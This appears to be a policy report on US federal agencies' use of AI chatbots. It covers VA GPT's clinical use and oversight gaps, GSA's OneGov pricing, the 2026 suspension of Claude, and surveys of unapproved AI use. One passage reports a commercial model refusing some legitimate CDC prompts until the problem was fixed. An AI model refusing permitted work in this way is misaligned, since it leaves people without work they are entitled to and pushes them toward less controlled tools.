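This is weak evidence that the chatbots were safe. The reporting system had no category for AI, so a safety manager might file a wrong dose as a medication error without mentioning the chatbot. The manager might not even know a chatbot was involved, because the medical record did not mark notes drafted by AI. The fact that none of so many reports mentioned AI suggests that staff were not recording its role at all, though there would also be no mentions if clinicians had caught every serious error.

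VA could look for better evidence by reviewing past notes, as Victoria's child protection department did with its case files. VA has an advantage over that department because its staff sign in to VA GPT with their work credentials. VA might be able to match the times of chatbot sessions with those of new notes, then have clinicians check a sample. This could raise privacy questions for staff and patients, depending on what the system stores.

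The patient safety center noticed part of the problem before the inspectors did, and in 2025 it asked the Defense Department's health agency to add AI to the reporting system's list of causes. The agency made no formal decision. After the January memorandum, the center planned to add an AI category in an upcoming update and teach staff to recognize AI-related errors. VA's AI leaders also gave the center a seat on a committee that assesses AI. These steps should help, but the category is useful only when the person filing the report knows AI was involved.

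### The three recommendations and VHA's replies

The inspector general addressed its recommendations to the Under Secretary for Health, who leads VHA. The target date for all three is April 2027.

| Recommendation | Reply | Planned action |
|---|---|---|
| Review current use of the chatbots, define permitted clinical uses and oversight, and plan how to put this into effect | Agreed in principle | Write guidance on clinical use, with quality checks, staff responsibilities and penalties for inappropriate use |
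| Evaluate whether to adapt the safeguards for high-impact tools such as the scribe | Agreed | Write guidance to ensure testing, impact assessment, monitoring and training when staff use general-purpose AI in clinical work |
| Add AI risks to existing patient safety programs and train staff to report them | Agreed | Update the reporting systems and develop educational material |

In its second reply, VHA went further than the inspectors recommended, since they asked it only to evaluate whether to adapt the safeguards. VHA did not promise to label clinical use of the chatbots as high-impact, but the label will matter less if VHA carries out the testing and monitoring it described.

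The first reply is weaker because the inspectors asked for a review of how staff currently use the chatbots, and VHA plans to write guidance without one. VHA may therefore not know which tasks clinicians rely on them for. The threat of penalties could also discourage clinicians from admitting that a chatbot contributed to an error, which the patient safety center wants them to report.

VA's chief AI officer, Charles Worthington, announced his departure in March, and the under secretary who signed the replies resigned in July, according to Bureaucracy Times. Clinicians will have been using the chatbots for well over a year by the time the guidance is due.

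### VA's case for giving everyone a chatbot

VA had good reasons to want wide access. Its strategy put the cost of VA GPT at $1.25 per user per month, or about $125,000 a month for 100,000 people. Users estimated that it saved them two to three hours a week, and 70% of survey respondents said it had improved their job satisfaction. People who like a tool may be more willing to answer a survey about it, but at that price, even a few minutes saved each month would cover the cost. Worthington also doubted that VA could wait, telling members of Congress that "AI is here, whether we are ready or not" (House Committee on Veterans' Affairs, *Advancing VA Care Through Artificial Intelligence*, 2025).

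The best argument for approving a chatbot is that it could help protect patients' data. VA had not approved any public chatbot for sensitive information, and it told staff in training slides never to enter veterans' data into unapproved services. Yet staff could still open some public tools at work, including the search chatbot Perplexity and the medical chatbot OpenEvidence. VA summarized the distinction in the slides as "Allowed ≠ Approved". A clinician without an official chatbot could therefore easily give a patient's history to an outside company under its public terms. An official chatbot gives staff a permitted place to do the work, though it may not draw them away from consumer accounts.

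Worthington told Congress that VA's agreements allow vendors to use protected health information only for the contracted purpose. He also said the language models run in a part of the supplier's cloud that VA has set aside and that must meet its security requirements. Staff sign in to VA GPT, so the department can also know who its users are. If staff used consumer accounts instead, the department would have neither these data terms nor a list of users.

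But a secure server does not make a summary that omits an allergy any less dangerous, and a list of users does not show who used the chatbot for patient care. Approving the product settled who could hold the data. VA still had to decide which clinical tasks the chatbots were good enough for, how to test them and how to learn from their errors.

The regulator in Victoria had Copilot barred from child protection work, but VA could take the less drastic step of approving chatbots for particular clinical tasks. The inspectors suggested that VA refine prompts systematically and test them for errors. VA could not do this for every prompt a clinician might write, but most of the shared clinical prompts were for drafting notes, so a small set of tested templates might cover much of what clinicians already use chatbots for.

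## Whether supplying approved chatbots reduces use of personal accounts

An official chatbot might draw staff away from consumer accounts. The US government has made such chatbots cheap for federal agencies through OneGov, a program in which the General Services Administration (GSA) negotiates with suppliers for the whole government. Agencies accepted the offer quickly, but unapproved use was still common in surveys a year later. The surveys can't show how much higher it would have been without the official chatbots.

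### What GSA offered and why

On August 6, 2025, GSA (2025) announced that it would offer ChatGPT Enterprise for $1 per agency. Six days later, it offered up to a year of Anthropic's chatbot, Claude, at the same price (GSA, 2025). Google's Gemini cost 47 cents per agency. GSA also launched USAi, a free shared platform where staff could try models from several companies through one chat window. By December, 43 agencies had signed up for the cheap contracts, according to Federal News Network.

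Supplying approved chatbots could restore an agency's control, because an employee who gets an official version of the same product would have little reason to keep using her own account. Once she switches, the agency's contract covers her prompts, and the agency can close the account when she leaves. Agencies can also use contracts to apply other policies. A December 2025 memorandum from the White House budget office required agencies to add terms on truthfulness and political neutrality when they buy language models. They could not add those terms to an employee's personal account.

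GSA's officials gave a different reason for the program. Laura Stanton, the acting head of its purchasing service, said that agencies wanted to try new technology before committing to a long acquisition. Zach Whitman, GSA's chief AI officer, told a conference in May 2026 that agencies were reluctant to buy everyone a license just to find out whether a chatbot was useful. According to MeriTalk (2026), he said USAi was meant to give everyone access and use the resulting data to work out what it was worth. Neither official described reducing the use of personal accounts as a goal, so GSA may not have collected data showing whether it fell.

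### Millions have access, but fewer may be using it

By May 2026, agencies had placed more than 120 orders for OneGov's AI products, giving about 3.4 million people access, according to FedScoop's *OneGov AI deals are ending* (2026). In September, GSA (2026) reported roughly 3.5 million federal employees with access. That figure presumably includes the armed forces, since the civilian workforce is much smaller.

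These figures count people who could use a chatbot. OpenAI told FedScoop in August that it had more than a million users across federal, state and local government, but in its September announcement it described them as employees who "have access". Even if all of them were active federal users, they would be less than a third of GSA's total. Whitman also reported a wide gap between heavy and light users.

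USAi grew more slowly. Fifteen agencies were using it in April 2026 and others were on a waiting list, according to Nextgov/FCW's *GSA to require agencies to pay for USAi* (2026).

Most of the introductory prices have since ended.

| Product | Introductory price | Terms in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | $1 per agency | Half off usage charges, with no monthly user fee, until December 31, 2028 |
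| Claude | $1 per agency | 40% off usage charges, with no minimum purchase |
| Gemini | $0.47 per agency | Same price, extended to February 28, 2027 |
| USAi | Free | A platform fee plus the cost of usage |

FedScoop covered each change in *OpenAI, GSA strike OneGov deal for ChatGPT through 2028* (Will, 2026), *GSA expands OneGov agreement with Anthropic, touting steep discounts* (Wilkinson, 2026), *Google again extends GSA OneGov deal for Gemini* (Will, 2026), and *USAi is no longer free for federal agencies, website update says* (Will, 2026).

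The new usage charges depend on tokens, the short pieces of text that a model reads and writes. Under the $1 deal, an agency paid nothing extra if an employee summarized long reports all day, but now each report adds to the bill. Wilkinson quotes Forrester analyst Tracy Woo, who warned that "a small group of power users" can account for a disproportionate share of costs.

An agency that caps chatbot usage to protect its budget will mostly restrict its heaviest users, who are also the most likely to open a personal account when they reach the cap. This could weaken the case for using official chatbots to limit the use of personal accounts. Agencies have paid the new prices for only a few months, so it is too early to know whether heavy users are switching.

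### Five weeks without Claude

Federal staff lost one of their official chatbots in 2026. On February 27, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products after the company refused to drop its contractual limits on using Claude for mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. GSA removed Claude from USAi and the Multiple Award Schedule the same day. It also ended the OneGov deal, according to Axios' *These federal agencies may have a Claude problem now* (2026).

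The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) describes the agencies' reactions. The Office of Personnel Management blocked Claude immediately, and the Department of Health and Human Services announced it would disable its enterprise version. The Department of Veterans Affairs suspended access on March 3. By the end of that week, Anthropic's models were no longer available on the Treasury's systems.

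The State Department kept its staff chatbot, StateChat, online but replaced Claude Sonnet 4.5 with an older model, OpenAI's GPT-4.1, according to an internal document described in Nextgov/FCW's *State offloads Claude as underpinning model in flagship StateChat* (2026). GPT-4.1's training data ended in May 2024, 13 months earlier than Claude's, according to Defense One (2026). Employees who had built customized assistants on Claude had until March 6 to move them to another tool.

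The court issued a preliminary injunction on March 26, and in early April GSA (2026) restored Claude to USAi and the Schedule. Agencies could still choose something else under the injunction if they had a lawful reason. On August 27 the court ruled that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its public criticism. GSA announced the new Claude discount two months later.

These events show that an agency can withdraw a chatbot it supplies from thousands of employees in days, which would be impossible if each had opened her own account. The president's order covered all use of Anthropic's technology, so an official who kept using a personal Claude account for work would have violated it. But removing Claude from the Schedule would not have stopped her. The Department of Homeland Security's leaders also ordered firewall blocks, but these would not affect a private phone.

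The removal of Claude was also a chance to test whether official access keeps staff off personal accounts. If it does, some staff should return to those accounts when they lose access, especially at agencies that relied heavily on Claude. The court's order describes what agencies did but not whether their employees switched to another official chatbot, opened personal accounts or stopped using chatbots.

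### How common is unapproved use?

The clearest recent figure comes from a 2026 survey by Thomson Reuters, which sells software, including AI tools, to governments and other professional customers. In the survey, 27% of government professionals reported using AI tools that their organization had not approved, compared with 34% of professionals in all industries. *Shadow AI in government* (Butler, 2026), published on the company's website, gives both figures but not the number of government respondents, their countries or the exact question.

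Public servants may underreport unapproved use because reporting it means admitting they broke a rule. But the definition covers any unsanctioned AI tool, so someone who once tried an unapproved transcription app counts the same as someone who pastes case files into a chatbot every day. The result suggests that a substantial minority uses unapproved AI, but does not show how often or for what.

In Canada, the consultancy KPMG (2025) found that half of the public servants who used AI in their jobs relied on publicly available tools, while only 22% of public sector organizations had adopted AI. This is consistent with staff turning to public tools when their employer offers none. But some employers allow public tools, as Everett and Bellingham did, so the figure for public tools doesn't measure unapproved use. KPMG advises organizations on adopting AI and used the results to urge governments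 to move faster.

Public First surveyed public servants for its 2026 index of AI adoption, which compares ten countries. It found that 74% used AI, and that most had started within the past year. It also found that, among public servants in some workplaces, 64% sign in to AI tools at work with a personal account and 70% have a manager who doesn't know they use AI. Both of these figures are widely quoted, including in *U.K. Government AI Adoption*, an article by Kiteworks, which sells data security products.

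| Survey | People the percentage describes | What they reported | Result | Is it necessarily unapproved? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thomson Reuters, relayed by Butler | Government professionals | Using AI tools their organization had not sanctioned | 27% | Yes |
| KPMG | Canadian public servants who use AI at work | Relying on publicly available tools | 50% | No, some employers allow them |
| Public First, relayed by Kiteworks | Public servants in workplaces with weak support | Using personal logins for AI at work | 64% | No, the employer may permit it |
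| The same | The same | Using AI without their manager knowing | 70% | No, the tool itself may be approved |

The percentages cannot be ranked or read as a trend because they describe different groups and different behavior. For example, the 27% figure is for a group that includes people who never use AI, while the 64% figure is for a group selected for its poor conditions. The gap between them therefore doesn't mean that unapproved use is more than twice as common in workplaces with weak support.

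*GenAI in EU public administrations* (2026), from the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, summarizes a study based on 31 interviews in eight administrations. It reports that generative AI has "quietly become part of daily life" for many civil servants and that most administrations are still working out how to manage it. Such interviews can help explain unapproved use, but 31 of them can't show how widespread it is.

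The web logs from Victoria's child protection department showed that almost 13% of the workforce had opened ChatGPT. They are stronger evidence than the surveys in one respect, because they do not rely on staff to report their use honestly. But they recorded visits from office devices, which is not what the surveys asked about.

### Does better support cause the difference?

Public First's figures seem to support supplying official tools, but they are weak evidence that doing so reduces use of personal accounts. One problem is that Kiteworks describes the group behind the 64% and 70% in two ways. Its article on the UK describes them as public servants in "low-enablement environments", while its *Shadow AI Crisis* says they work in agencies that have not provided approved AI tools. Only the second description would isolate the effect of having an official chatbot, and it appears to be a simplification,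 because Public First's measure of support covers technical help and investment as well as access to approved tools.

The comparison may also be partly circular. Public First gives "whether workers use workplace tools rather than personal or shadow systems" as an example of what the measure evaluates. If those answers count toward a workplace's score, personal logins lower the score, so they would be more common in low-scoring workplaces even if official chatbots had no effect on them.

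Even a measure without this flaw would not show whether supplying a chatbot reduces the use of personal accounts. A well-run agency is more likely to provide a good chatbot, but also to train its staff, explain its rules and approve requests quickly. Its employees might use fewer personal accounts even without the chatbot. Comparing countries is harder still. Saudi Arabia scored 66 out of 100 on the index and Germany 44, but their civil services differ in many ways besides the AI tools they supply.

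The bias could also run the other way. An agency that discovers widespread unapproved use may buy chatbot licenses in response. A survey taken soon afterward would find many employees still using personal accounts, so the official chatbot would look useless even if it had begun to reduce that use.

Butler argues that approved alternatives help, but her article gives no before-and-after figures. Thomson Reuters published its survey almost a year after GSA's first $1 chatbot deal, but the survey's 27% figure can't show whether cheap official chatbots reduced the use of personal accounts. The published result doesn't separate US federal employees from other government professionals, or people with an official chatbot from those without one, and it includes no earlier figure for comparison.

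GSA's data on the official tools would not show whether staff use personal accounts less. The new agreement requires OpenAI to give GSA usage data, according to Bot Mutiny's *GSA OneGov Agreement With OpenAI* (2026), a blog post that summarizes GSA's OneGov page. Suppose an agency's staff begin sending 10,000 prompts a week to its official chatbot. The official logs would look the same whether staff had moved that work from personal accounts or had previously done it by hand and kept their personal accounts for other tasks.

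USAi's waiting list made a better test possible. Agencies on the list had also asked for the platform, which makes them a fairer comparison than agencies that never did. Both groups could have counted the employees who opened consumer chatbots from office computers before and after the first group joined. If that number fell at the agencies that joined but not at those still waiting, the official tool would be the likely reason.

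In such a study, agencies on the waiting list could also buy a $1 license, which would shrink the difference between the groups. Anonymous surveys would have to cover private phones. Agencies would also have to launch their own chatbots and block public ones in different months, or nobody could tell which change had reduced visits to the public ones. Homeland Security's combination of DHSChat and a network block has this problem.

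Supplying an official chatbot probably reduces the use of personal accounts somewhat. Some people open a free account only because they have nothing else, and some of them would very likely switch to an equally good tool on their office computer. The published evidence does not support a specific estimate of how many switch.

### Why staff might keep a personal account

Many employees will notice if the official chatbot is worse than the one on their phone. After the State Department changed models, a free account could give a better-informed answer than StateChat on subjects that had changed since May 2024. Official tools can also refuse legitimate work. In 2025 the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention was using Anthropic's ordinary commercial model, which declined some of its prompts. The court's order records that Anthropic worked with the agency to fix this, but an employee with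 a deadline might have tried another company's chatbot in the meantime.

Slow approval gives people another reason to use personal accounts, as it did with cloud software under FedRAMP. Butler points out that free tools are available immediately, while government software often takes a long time to buy and approve. OneGov makes buying faster, but an agency still has to authorize the product and give people accounts. An employee who starts using a free chatbot during that wait may have a year of saved conversations in it by the time the official one is available.

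People are reluctant to give up such a history. Jessica Tillipman, the procurement law specialist, told a webinar that she "would weep" if she had to destroy her Claude account, because her projects are in it. She was describing how organizations become attached to a supplier, but the same attachment can keep civil servants on the personal accounts they had first.

Some staff may also prefer a chatbot that their employer can't monitor. USAi has a management console that tracks usage, which Whitman presented as one of the platform's advantages. An employee may see it as a drawback if she worries that her manager will think less of her for using AI, or will give her more work once he knows how quickly she finishes. The 70% who used AI without their manager's knowledge might include people with this motive, but would also include people whose manager never asked.

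Uncertainty about the rules can have a similar effect. Kiteworks, citing Public First's index, reports that two in five British civil servants were unsure what they could use AI for, although Microsoft's Copilot is the main approved tool across much of central government. Someone unsure whether she may summarize a complaint with Copilot could decide not to use AI, or use it privately to avoid the question.

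Agencies need a different response to each of these reasons. An agency can fix a poor model by buying a better one and can shorten a wait by approving products sooner. Buying another product won't remove the wish for privacy, but the agency could promise to use the logs only for security and records, not to judge individual performance. Buying more tools also does little about how people use the official one, as the unassessed clinical use of VA's chatbots showed.

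### The price of getting staff used to a product

Tillipman is the most prominent critic of the OneGov prices. In a March 2026 paper quoted by FedScoop, she argued that a nominal fee makes a deal seem low-risk while "operational dependency, and reduced negotiating leverage, arrive later". She noted that federal purchasing rules already include a warning about suppliers that bid below cost to win a customer and recover the money afterward. She thought agencies should have used the promotional period to secure their later terms and the ability to leave.

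Dudley (2026), in *The Federal Government Is Rushing Toward AI*, sees the government's cheap AI deals as a repeat of what happened when Microsoft gave agencies free security upgrades after cyberattacks in the early 2020s. Agencies came to rely on the upgrades and then found it hard to leave.

The first renewals only partly confirm these warnings. OpenAI and Anthropic did end their nominal $1 prices, but both agreed to large discounts with no minimum purchase, and Google kept its price at 47 cents. Agencies with three competing suppliers evidently still had some leverage. But a percentage discount gives limited protection because the company sets the list price. Bot Mutiny reports that the OpenAI agreement includes most-favored pricing, which usually entitles a customer to the best price offered to comparable customers. Such a clause would not prevent a general price increase.

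The State Department's experience suggests that changing suppliers is technically feasible but disruptive for staff. The department quickly replaced the model behind its chatbot, but employees had to accept older information and move their customized assistants within a week. An agency that wanted to leave a supplier over price would have more time to prepare, though its staff would face some of the same disruption.

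Dependence is also partly a sign that an official chatbot is useful. Employees who rely on it every day are less likely to need a personal account, but more likely to open one if the agency withdraws the chatbot. An agency that may want to change suppliers therefore needs a replacement ready before the old contract ends. A platform like USAi can help because it offers several companies' models through the same chat window. When GSA suspended Claude there, staff could in principle choose another model without leaving the platform, though few agencies had joined by then.
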